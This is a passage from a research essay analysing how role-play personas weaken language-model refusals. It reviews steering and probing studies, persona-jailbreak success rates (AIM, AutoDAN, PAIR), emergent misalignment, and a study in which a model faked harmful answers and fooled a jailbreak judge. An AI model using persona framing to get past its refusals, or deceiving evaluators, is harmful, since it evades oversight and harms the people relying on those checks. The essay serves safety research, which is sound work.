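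The 96.8% is weaker evidence than the results from later layers, because removing a direction at the layer where you just added it mostly cancels the edit. By the later layers, the model had already used the added signal in further computation. Removing the direction at layer 22 restored refusal to 85.9%, and at layer 24 to 49.8%. So the persona signal seems to suppress refusal late in the network.

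It is less clear that this has much to do with a character. The trait was compliance, so the direction may represent a willingness to answer more than a change in who is speaking. It was also nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the assistant from other characters. Of the steered output, 56.2% was incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and only 42.2% counted as getting past the refusal. Zhong and Li tested only two small models, and the effect was weaker in the other, Qwen2.5 7B, where refusal fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

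A persona signal can remove refusal, but role-play jailbreaks may not depend on one. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this by suppressing a persona direction during a role-play attack. The attack still succeeded 79.5% of the time, barely less than before. Strengthening the refusal direction instead cut success to 38.0%, and doing both cut it to 17.5%. Suppressing the persona direction therefore made some difference, but mainly when refusal was also strengthened. Steering the model toward the assistant character may do more than suppressing one persona, since Lu and colleagues give examples in which it turned answers to persona-based jailbreaks into refusals.

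### The controls a success rate needs

To attribute a success rate to a character, a researcher also needs at least two other rates for the same requests, one for the same prompt without the character and one with a harmless character in its place. Everything else should stay fixed. In their first comparison of plain and wrapped requests, Chowdhury and colleagues also dropped a standard system message from the wrapped prompts for three of the four models. Refusal fell steeply, but we can't tell from that comparison how much of the fall came from the wrapper. They kept the system message the same across the eight combinations.

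Even if the researcher replaces the character with neutral text of the same length, the comparison can't distinguish the effect of Marta from the effect of having any role at all.

Some evidence suggests that giving a model any role may reduce refusal. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychology experiments on language models, either of two personas sharply reduced refusal compared with no persona. The paper notes that separating the effect of "any assigned role" from that of a particular personality would require a persona without traits, such as a bare name. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models eight fictional characters without any jailbreak. At the start of a conversation, the models complied with harmful requests more often with a character than without one. But the eight included villains as well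 as comic figures, so the average doesn't show whether a harmless character would have had the same effect.

The table shows how these controls could separate three explanations for an 80% success rate with Marta. All the numbers are invented.

| What the prompt says in place of the persona | Marta's values matter | Any role weakens refusal | The rest of the prompt does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, who thinks recipes belong to everybody | 80% | 80% | 80% |
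| A bare name | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Marta, who thinks recipes should stay secret | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The secretive Marta is the most useful harmless character because she should give a different answer from the original. If the wrapper still gets the recipe 80% of the time with a character who believes in keeping recipes secret, the character isn't determining the answer.

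If the rate falls to 20%, it is still unclear whether the character or the assistant is refusing. Secretive Marta may be refusing for her own reasons, or her views on secrecy may have triggered the rule the model was trained to follow. If she also refuses the harmless request for shortbread, the character is probably the one refusing.

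## Do measurements inside the model rise and fall with the success rate?

When the secretive Marta refuses, we can't tell from her reply whether the character or the assistant made the decision. We might be able to tell from the model's activations, if some direction in them tracked who was speaking. Researchers have found directions that track something about characters, and pushing the activations along them changes how often the model gives harmful answers. But in the largest test, distance from the assistant explained only 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The evidence on directions for particular villains is harder to use, because most of it can't separate the character from the subject matter.

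### Finding a direction for the assistant

Lu and colleagues located the assistant by having three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play many other characters. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from *consultant* and *gamer* to *ghost* and *leviathan*. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every system prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. The questions were meant to bring out differences between characters, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work.

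A judge model then labelled the responses. A response was *fully role-playing* if the model took on the role and never mentioned being an AI. It was *somewhat role-playing* if the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's traits. The researchers dropped responses with no role-playing and any category with fewer than ten responses for a role. For the rest, they averaged the activations over all the response tokens. They also averaged the activations from 1,200 responses each model gave to the same questions without an assigned role, with either a neutral system prompt or none.

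The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant's average and the average of the $K$ fully played roles:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{h}_k.$$

A new response's position on the axis, called its activation projection, is the dot product of its activations with $v$ scaled to length 1. A higher value means that the response is more like the assistant's and less like the average role's.

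Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so Lu and colleagues checked whether this one was important in how the models represent characters. They ran a principal component analysis, excluding the assistant, to find the directions along which the roles differ most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators and reviewers at the other. The assistant fell almost exactly at the evaluators' end, and the direction was similar to $v$ (cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer). So the biggest difference between characters, as these models represent them, seems to be how much they resemble the assistant.

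The axis isn't just a product of safety training either. When the researchers pushed two base models along it, the models more often completed sentences about their own purpose by describing supportive professions such as therapist and consultant.

### Pushing the model back toward the assistant

In the jailbreak test, which covered 44 categories of harm, the success rate was 65.3% to 88.5% with a persona and 0.5% to 4.5% without one. The judge's ratings matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 responses.

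Those rates differ partly because the persona changes what some of the questions are about. One question, harmless when asked plainly, is how alternative news sources can gain followers and credibility. It becomes a question about disinformation only because the persona is a conspiracy theorist. The assistant has no reason to refuse the plain version, so a low rate without the persona doesn't show that the assistant was refusing. The persona's text clearly affects the rate, but this may be because it supplies the topic, not because the character controls the model.

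The steering experiments avoid this problem, since they change the model's activations and leave the prompt alone. Lu and colleagues added a multiple of $v$ to a middle layer's activations at every token. Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced harmful responses, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still answered, but harmlessly. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist, it recommended vandalism and cyber attacks. After steering, it recommended boycotts and reports to regulators.

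Steering in the other direction raised the harmful rate slightly. In a separate test with roles that resemble the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, it made the models more likely to give themselves an invented name or human life story. Strong steering produced mystical, theatrical prose, so the far end of the axis doesn't seem to correspond to a villain or any other single character.

Steering changes every response, including ordinary ones. The researchers also tried a more selective method, activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold $\tau$:

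$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Suppose the threshold is 5. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and brings the projection up to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set the threshold close to the assistant's typical value and applied the formula to 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

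Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, with almost no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the best settings using these same tests, so the results might be a little worse on new prompts. Still, this is good evidence that the model's position on the axis causally affects harmful responses.

It also shows that the position is only part of the explanation. The 60% is a share of the harmful responses, and a little over 40% of them remained. With starting rates between 65.3% and 88.5%, roughly 26% to 35% of all responses would still be harmful. These models could evidently give harmful answers while several of their layers stayed at or above the assistant's typical value.

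In one conversation, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading. With capping, Qwen still took on the role, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. One conversation is weak evidence, but it suggests that capping can change a character's decisions without changing its voice. A judge that checked only whether Qwen spoke like a broker would have missed the difference.

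### How much of the harm does distance explain?

In the main experiment on this question, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 innocuous questions to make 2,750 conversation openings. The model answered the innocuous question in its role, and the researchers recorded the projection of that answer. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions and calculated the share of harmful replies.

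The further an opening's answer was from the assistant, the more harmful replies tended to follow, with a correlation of $r = 0.39$ to $0.52$. Squaring $r$ gives the share of variance that a straight line explains:

$$0.39^2 = 0.15, \qquad 0.52^2 = 0.27.$$

So a linear effect of distance left 73% to 85% of the variation in harm between openings unexplained. Distance would probably explain even less of the variation between single replies, because each of these rates covers 440 questions, which averages out much of the randomness.

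The projection came from the turn before the harmful question, so it can't simply reflect that question's subject. But it also misses any change in the model's state when the question is asked. If the assistant regained control at that moment and refused, the recorded projection would still be the one from the role-play.

The relationship between the projection and the rate of harmful replies may also be nonlinear. Openings near the assistant's end very rarely led to harmful replies, while the rate further out depended on the role. *Angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant, but *demon* led to more harm. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that moving away from the assistant makes harmful traits possible but not certain. On that reading, a projection near the assistant's would be fairly good evidence that a harmful reply is unlikely, and a distant one would be little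 evidence either way. A nearby projection may be weaker evidence with jailbreaks, because most of these openings were ordinary roles, and the capped models gave harmful answers to real jailbreaks.

The projection also depends heavily on what the user asks for. In a separate set of simulated conversations, the researchers could predict 53% to 77% of the variance in a reply's projection from the meaning of the user's latest message. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the model near the assistant. Emotional confessions and requests for a particular author's voice moved it away.

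This is a problem for studying jailbreaks because many forbidden requests are for practical instructions. If Marta reminisces about her years at the oven, the projection will probably be low. If she then lists the gingerbread recipe in numbered steps, the projection will probably rise, even if she is just as much in control as before. A researcher comparing the two replies might conclude that the assistant, rather than Marta, had written the recipe.

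### Leaving the assistant and becoming someone in particular

The angel and the demon can look alike on the axis because of how it is built. Averaging over hundreds of roles removes most of what distinguishes one role from another. If the two have the same projection, then

$$\langle \bar{h}_{\text{angel}} - \bar{h}_{\text{demon}},\ v \rangle = 0.$$

The generous Marta and the secretive Marta might be equally far from the assistant along the axis, although one gives away the recipe and the other keeps it. If so, the entire difference between their activations is at right angles to the axis, and the projection can't detect it. A study of control therefore needs to measure both how far the model has moved from the assistant and which character it has become.

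The compliant-persona direction that Zhong and Li used to suppress refusal barely overlaps with the assistant axis. The cosine was 0.10 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 7B, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap. The refusal direction also barely overlaps with the assistant axis, with cosines of −0.12 and −0.06 in the same models. These small overlaps fit the steering result, in which moving toward the assistant produced harmless answers much more than refusals.

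The same persona can also affect the success rate differently depending on the attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested five personas on seven models with three attacks. Giving Llama 2 7B a conscientious persona didn't change the success rate of the AutoDAN attack, but it raised PAIR's by 4 percentage points and LAA's by 56. Activations measured on the persona prompt alone, before any attack was added, would have been the same in all three cases.

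The trait *conscientious* was behind a 56-point increase in the success rate, yet it was one of the most assistant-like traits when Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with traits instead of roles. A persona might therefore raise a success rate a lot without moving the model far from the assistant. Confirming this would require measuring both quantities in one model, because these results come from two studies of different models.

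The axis may also mean different things in different languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the Chinese axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English axis, lower than for any other language with plenty of training text. It suggests this may be because the Chinese assistant's character partly consists of following rules about politically sensitive topics. If so, a shift along the Chinese axis could partly mean that the model has stopped following those rules. A study of jailbreaks in Chinese would at least need to recompute the axis from Chinese responses.

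### Directions for harmful characters

Other researchers have looked for directions that represent a particular kind of bad character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice until it misbehaved on unrelated subjects. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, and steered the original model with them to see which ones caused the misbehaviour.

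The most effective feature was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues then measured the feature on 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and 15,000 harmless instructions. They used another model, o3-mini, to identify the jailbreaks that described a rule-breaking persona in detail. The feature's peak activation distinguished these persona jailbreaks from the harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from the other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak has a higher peak activation than a randomly chosen prompt from the other group, so guessing would score 0.5.

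These scores are impressive, but they measure how well the feature sorts prompts. The researchers didn't separate the jailbreaks that worked from those that failed, and a persona prompt that the model refuses could activate the feature just as strongly as one that succeeds. The feature can also become more active before behaviour changes. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. That would be useful for early warning, but it means that higher activity doesn't show that the character controls the model.

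There also seems to be more than one bad character to look for. Turning up the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained characters into two open models by fine-tuning them on answers written by an evil character, a sycophantic one, or one that confidently makes things up. They then gave each model 100 malicious requests in prompts framed to suit the character, and counted a response as successful only if it contained something usable, such as code or step-by-step instructions.

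| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Makes things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The prompts were the same before and after training, so the increase must come from the training. Fine-tuning on the evil character left MMLU exam scores almost unchanged, while fine-tuning on incorrect advice lowered them. Evidently, a harmful character can strongly influence a model without any general loss of knowledge. This is another reason not to read a low jailbreak tax as a sign that no character is in control.

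But these characters were trained into the weights. The original models hardly ever complied with the same prompts, so the table doesn't show what a prompt can do without that training. The judge's scores in the last column are also open to doubt. The judge credited a character trained to fabricate with usable instructions 72% and 81% of the time, but it probably couldn't tell whether the instructions would work.

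Su and colleagues computed a direction for the evil character and projected the average activations of each response onto it. In the evil version of Qwen, responses to successful persona prompts had much higher projections than responses to direct malicious requests that had failed. They found the same in a version where a trigger phrase switched the character on. In that version, higher projections also correlated with more evil behaviour, as scored by a judge model. They describe this evidence as correlational.

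### Does the reading follow the character or the topic?

A direction may become more active under villain prompts simply because the text is about villainy. In real chat data, the toxic persona feature was highly active on jailbreaks, but also on passages that users had flagged as offensive, some of which may have involved no character. Comparing persona jailbreaks with other jailbreaks helps, since both involve forbidden topics. But persona jailbreaks by definition describe a rule-breaker in detail, so their text may still be more offensive.

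Prompt length could also inflate the scores. Wang and colleagues used the feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and a longer prompt has more tokens where a high value could occur. Detailed persona prompts tend to be much longer than plain instructions.

A more basic problem with the comparison by Su and colleagues is that the successful and failed cases differed in both their prompts and their responses. Successful responses are full of malicious content, while failed ones are probably polite refusals, so averaging activations over the response could produce a large gap even if the direction only tracked malicious wording.

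An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a researcher tries 100 requests in a villain wrapper, of which 80 succeed, and 100 plain requests, of which 5 succeed. Suppose also that the internal reading is always high with the wrapper and always low without it. Then 80 of the 85 successes have a high reading, or 94%, but only 20 of the 115 failures do, or 17%. If the researcher uses the reading to predict success, its AUROC is

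$$\frac{0.94 + (1 - 0.17)}{2} \approx 0.88.$$

Among the prompts with the wrapper, the 80 successes and the 20 failures have exactly the same reading. The measurement only detects that the prompt contains a villain, which the researcher already knew, so it is weaker evidence of a link between the character and success than it appears.

### What a fair comparison would look like

One remedy is to compare successes and failures of the same prompt, as *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) did with AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak. It sampled 100 responses to one fixed prompt from each model, and a judge labelled each response as complying or refusing. A simple classifier was then used to predict the label from activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth positions. The activations contained a readable signal in some models and a much weaker one in Mistral 7B, although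 Mistral's responses were too unevenly split between complying and refusing for a good test.

Fixing the prompt rules out differences in topic and length, but it also makes the model's activations the same in every run until the sampled words begin to differ. Any later signal might therefore reflect the words already written, such as the start of an apology. The classifier could also use any difference between complying and refusing, and there would be one whether or not a character was involved.

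To test the character, the researcher could extend the swap between the generous and the secretive Marta by writing many short variants of each and putting them into the same wrapper with the same request for gingerbread. For each variant, the researcher would measure the model's reading on a "generous Marta" direction. This direction would have to be found using different descriptions of Marta from the ones in the test, to make sure it didn't just pick up particular words. The reading should come from the last token before the reply, when the model hasn't yet written anything harmful or apologetic. The researcher would then sample perhaps 100 replies per variant and check whether variants with higher readings had higher success rates.

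The reading might track the topic instead of the character, so this needs a separate check. The reading should stay high when the generous Marta gets a request for shortbread, because the character is the same and only the request has changed. It should stay low when the assistant summarises a newspaper article about a stolen gingerbread recipe, because the forbidden subject is present without Marta. Danilov and colleagues used a similar pairing to build their own version of the assistant axis, running every prompt once with no system prompt and once with an assigned persona. They also estimated how far random features moved the model along the axis, to distinguish real effects from those that almost any change would produce.

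Even a measurement that passed these checks could be a side effect of whatever determines the answer. The researcher would also have to change the model's activations along Marta's direction, as Lu and colleagues did along the assistant's direction with capping. If removing Marta's direction stopped the gingerbread recipe and left the shortbread recipe as good as before, she was probably making the decision. If both recipes got worse, the edit may only have damaged the model. If the gingerbread recipe still appeared, either something else in the prompt was producing it or the direction had captured only part of the character.

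## Does the model take on the character's beliefs or only its lines?

Suppose Marta also believes that salt makes dough rise. A model playing her might write that it does while its activations still represent the claim as false. Or it might start to treat the claim as true and put extra salt in every recipe she gives. In both cases Marta could be deciding who gets the gingerbread recipe, but in the second she would also have changed what the model treats as fact.

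To tell whether a model takes on a character's beliefs or only its lines, researchers use truth probes, which read the model's activations, and follow-up questions, which test whether the model sticks to a claim. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, role-play barely changed the probe's reading, while in the other, a conversation reversed it.

### Training and reading a truth probe

A truth probe is a linear probe that learns to separate true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false factual statements. They recorded the activations $x$ at the final token of each statement, and logistic regression then found weights $w$ and an offset $b$ for which

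$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones. To read a new statement, they ran it through the model and calculated $z$ at the same position.

Chat formatting shifts all of these scores up or down, so a raw score means little by itself. To compare fine-tuned models with the originals, the researchers rescaled the scores:

$$s = \frac{z - \bar z_{\text{false}}}{\bar z_{\text{true}} - \bar z_{\text{false}}}.$$

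The average false statement now scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. If the raw averages are −2 for false statements and 3 for true ones, a claim with a raw score of −1 has a rescaled score of 0.2. If training raises the claim's raw score to −0.75 and doesn't change the averages, its rescaled score rises to 0.25, a shift of +0.05.

The probe's accuracy also depends on the layer. The researchers trained it on plain text but used it on text in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56, but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Some of the study's analyses use layer 30, so they are weaker evidence.

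### What the reading might track instead of belief

Logistic regression uses whatever separates the two sets of training statements, which may not be truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that surrounding sentences often changed a probe's output even when they should not have affected whether the statement was true.

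Joshi et al. (2024) hypothesise that training text comes from groups of truthful and untruthful writers with recognisable features, and that a model learns to represent which kind is writing. If so, a truth probe partly measures how reliable the speaker seems. Prompting a model to play a swindler could then lower the probe's scores without changing what the model treats as fact.

A probe can also track the expected answer instead of the true one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions about basic facts. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe then scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. It had probably learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers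 added opposite-day examples to its training data for their later experiments.

Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether their truth probe might instead detect what a persona would endorse. They trained a second probe to separate false claims the persona would have believed from false claims it would have rejected. This probe was 95.2% accurate, but its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. The model therefore seems to represent truth and the persona's endorsement separately.

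### What role-play did to the reading

The study's main results cover 15 personas. Ten are historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Niccolò Machiavelli, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed, such as that an aether carries light waves, and 120 false claims on matched topics that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, the persona's views are a likely reason if only the claims the person would have believed move toward the true side.

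The researchers induced the personas in several ways. They used a system prompt that described the person's identity, period, style of speech and limits of knowledge, or showed the model up to 32 questions with first-person biographical answers that never named the person. For persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character.

The researchers checked whether the model had taken on the persona by asking it five identity questions, five times each. It answered as the persona 100% of the time with the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning. With the biographical answers, it did so only about half the time, ranging from 80% to 100% for the more famous people to 0% for some obscure ones.

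The truth readings moved much less. Persona fine-tuning raised the average reading for false claims the persona believes by 0.05 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.04 on Qwen 3 8B. On Llama, that average ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims the persona would also have accepted. It must have started at about 0.38, well above the average for falsehoods in general, perhaps because people once found these claims plausible. Prompting also left the readings for these claims close to those for matched claims the persona would have rejected.

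But prompting had an effect specific to the persona. At layer 30 of Llama, the prompt lowered the raw scores of both true and false statements, but it lowered those of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.91, compared with 1.88 for matched falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues call this difference *protection*. At layer 56, which is more reliable, the difference was 0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas. So the prompt partly protected the falsehoods Darwin would have believed, but they still scored as false.

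This protection was much less consistent on Qwen. On the rescaled measure, the gap under prompting was only 0.033 and was positive for just nine personas. Much of the effect of the biographical answers may also come from a generally historical context. On Llama at layer 30, 32 answers about the right person gave a gap of 0.88, but answers about other historical people gave 0.67 and encyclopedia facts gave 0.33. On Qwen, however, only answers about the right person gave a positive gap.

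### Challenging a claim and reasoning from it

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted two behavioural tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which used them to study false facts that researchers implant in models. Both tests begin with a false claim written into the conversation as if the model had just said it.

In the challenge test, the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model classifies the next response as defending the claim, retracting it, hedging or making no sense. In the reasoning test, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. For example, if Marta has said that salt makes dough rise, the user might ask what to change about a loaf that came out flat. If she recommends more salt, she is reasoning from her claim.

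The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. Open Character Training starts from a written description of the persona's outlook, trains the model to prefer answers that fit that description, and then trains the model further on the persona's descriptions of itself. The emergently misaligned model was trained on bad medical advice and had no historical persona.

| Training | Shift in truth reading | False claims defended | False claims used in later reasoning |
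|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true claims that their personas would have accepted, but only 14.2% of the false ones. Modesty can't explain this gap, although the instructions for Darwin, for example, describe him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. The models defended just 0.5% of the matched falsehoods, so the personas' false beliefs did get some protection here too. Personas that came only from a prompt defended their false beliefs less often than the fine-tuned ones did.

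The models often retracted the claim while staying in character. A model playing Darwin could give up its claim about the aether and still sound like Darwin, so a persistent voice isn't good evidence that the belief persists.

The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable. The +0.28 is an average over claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, whereas the 56% and 82% come from 390 claims in 13 categories, including harmless facts. The emergently misaligned model defended false claims at high rates in all 13 categories, even where the truth reading had hardly changed, so some of this looks like a general tendency to defend its claims. Elsewhere, the paper also describes the +0.124 for Open Character Training as the gap between the persona's false beliefs and the matched falsehoods, which is a different quantity from the shifts in the other rows.

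The difference between persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment remains in a fairer comparison, where the two models were trained on 7,049 examples each with the same settings. The model playing the mathematician Ada Lovelace defended 3.3% of her false beliefs, while the emergently misaligned model defended 45.8% of its false claims. Their truth readings shifted by +0.17 and +0.44, respectively.

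Open Character Training is harder to classify. Its personas defended their beliefs about as firmly as the misaligned model did, but their truth reading changed less. They were also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that people of their period would have rejected. On Qwen, they defended 41.6% of their false beliefs.

A claim's probe score is only weakly related to whether the persona defends that claim when challenged. In an analysis using layer 30, the fine-tuned personas defended roughly 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was 0.21, so the score explained about 4% of the variation.

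Even if a claim passes both behavioural tests, it may be a belief of the character and not of the model in general. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model that was trained on documents saying that Qwen3 believes something false. The model acted as if it believed the claim when the system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues more generally that clever prompting alone can't reveal what a model really thinks, because the model can base its answer on anything in the prompt. A challenge to the claim is also part of the prompt, so the model may answer it with whatever the character would probably say next.

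### Conversations that reverse the reading

Lampinen and colleagues used their improved probe to follow Gemma 3 27B through whole conversations. They gave it yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the right and wrong answers, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \bigl[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\bigr].$$

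A question whose right answer scores 2 and whose wrong answer scores −1 adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation swaps the two scores, the question subtracts 3.

In one conversation, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed each as though it had and asked their questions at different points. In both cases, the margin on the conversation's own topic became negative, meaning the probe rated the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. The readings for basic science stayed roughly the same.

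Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the share it got right.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The right answers about consciousness are open to dispute, which is partly why the researchers added the chakras. The model's answers about unrelated facts generally don't change, except on identity questions, such as whether it is a large language model. Gemma did worse on these after playing a god, though they aren't really unrelated to that role.

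The readings could also change back. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. When the researchers extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the readings on chakras moved partway back toward the right answers.

The subject matter alone didn't have this effect. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and they changed much less after a story about a language model that became conscious than they did in the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as the result of playing a role rather than a more basic change in what the model knows or believes. But they tested only a few conversations and took their readings after the answer was already in the text, so they can't say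 whether the flipped representations cause the model's answers.

### Do the two results conflict?

In both studies, claims that suit the character gain relative to other claims, but the size of the effect differs. Darwin's beliefs moved a little, while Gemma's readings about chakras reversed.

Darwin's system prompt says who he is and what he knows but doesn't argue for the aether, whereas in the chakra conversation, the model's own earlier replies assert the claims that the researchers then test. The biographical answers are a useful comparison because they also put the model in a role through dialogue but don't argue for the tested claims. They produced some protection and no reversal, although the model took on the persona only about half the time.

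The studies also used different models, but that doesn't explain the difference, because Slocum and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, the model that had barely moved when it played Darwin. They wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact, with supporting detail, and kept the best one. With that prompt, a standard truth probe classified the false version as true and the real one as false for most facts, apart from the most absurd.

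Sturgeon and colleagues put the test statement in the user's turn, while Slocum and colleagues put it in the model's. This difference probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results didn't change much when they repeated their analysis with the statement in the model's turn.

The two studies probably don't conflict. The truth reading seems to reverse when the context asserts a claim in earnest, and to change little when the context only implies the claim or presents it as fiction. No one has tested this explanation directly. A researcher could test it by having one model play Darwin in two sets of conversations and argue for the aether in only one set. If the explanation is right, the aether reading should reverse in that set, while the reading for another Victorian error that nobody mentioned should stay low.

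A reversed probe reading doesn't show a firm belief either. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted by prompting often collapsed when the model had to scrutinise them or debate another model. In a stricter test, probes trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods could still distinguish most of these false facts from real knowledge.

### What this leaves open for jailbreaks

Neither study compared belief readings with attack success rates. One used Darwin and Curie as personas, but not to extract forbidden answers. Its extra personas include fictional villains such as HAL 9000 and Saruman, but the main results leave them out. Lampinen and colleagues describe their two main conversations as "some form of role-playing or jailbreaking", but they made no forbidden requests and report no success rate.

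Sturgeon and colleagues address this question only indirectly, by comparing truth readings with rates of misbehaviour after training. Truth readings on the atrocity claims shifted by +0.28 in a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, and by +0.51 in one that did so 38% of the time. Part of the larger shift also appeared on neutral facts. Both shifts came from fine-tuning, so a prompt may not produce the same pattern.

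*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* compares a probe of the model's internal state with a jailbreak judge, though the model isn't prompted to play a character. The researchers attacked Qwen3-32B with machine-generated strings on 50 harmful requests. When the system prompt told the model to fake its harmful answers, the HarmBench classifier counted the fakes as successes, but the probe flagged 96% of them as dishonest. When the model had an ordinary safety prompt, the probe classified the answers from successful attacks as honest.

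*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers a hint about real role-play attacks. It trained probes to predict a model's jailbroken answers on various subjects from its activations. For most subjects, the probes predicted those answers more accurately from activations on the jailbreak prompt, such as the role-play jailbreak AIM, than from activations on an innocuous prompt. This may mean that the model makes up some of its answers to suit the jailbreak instead of drawing on what it would represent without one.

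A truth probe may be less reliable on jailbroken models. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that models represent the same trait differently under different personas, and warns that probes may get worse as a model moves away from its default assistant. That warning concerns traits such as assertiveness, but truth probes may have the same weakness, which would matter most for persona-based jailbreaks.

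An unchanged truth reading also wouldn't show that the character had failed to take control. Marta and the assistant agree about what goes into gingerbread but disagree about whether to share the recipe. That is a difference in values, which a probe trained on factual statements may not detect.

Marta's mistaken belief about salt would make a better test. A researcher could sample many replies to the gingerbread request, with and without that belief in her description, and record which replies succeed, how much salt each recipe contains, and how the model represents the claim about salt just before it answers. If the recipes get saltier only when her description includes the belief, the belief is shaping the recipes. If Marta praises salt in every reply but the recipes contain a normal amount, the model has taken on her line but not her belief, though the character may still have led the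 model to share the recipe.

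## Does the character last, and does it spread to requests the attack did not make?

If Marta's belief about salt shapes her recipes, her shortbread should be as salty as her gingerbread, and so should a loaf she describes ten messages later. Likewise, a character who decides whether to give out one recipe should also decide other things, including things the attacker never asked about.

Two tests of control are *persistence*, whether the character still determines the model's decisions in later turns, and *spread*, whether it determines answers to requests that the attack didn't include. Harmless questions are especially useful for both, because the assistant has no reason to refuse them. Suppose the user asks whether a café should mind a rival copying its menu. If the model answers as Marta would and the assistant wouldn't, weakened refusal can't explain the answer.

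A character can control one reply without lasting or spreading to other requests. If it does last and spread, but only harmful requests were tested, that is weak evidence of control. Once a model has answered three harmful requests, answering a fourth may be the most likely continuation with or without the character.

### Does a model get stuck in a bad character?

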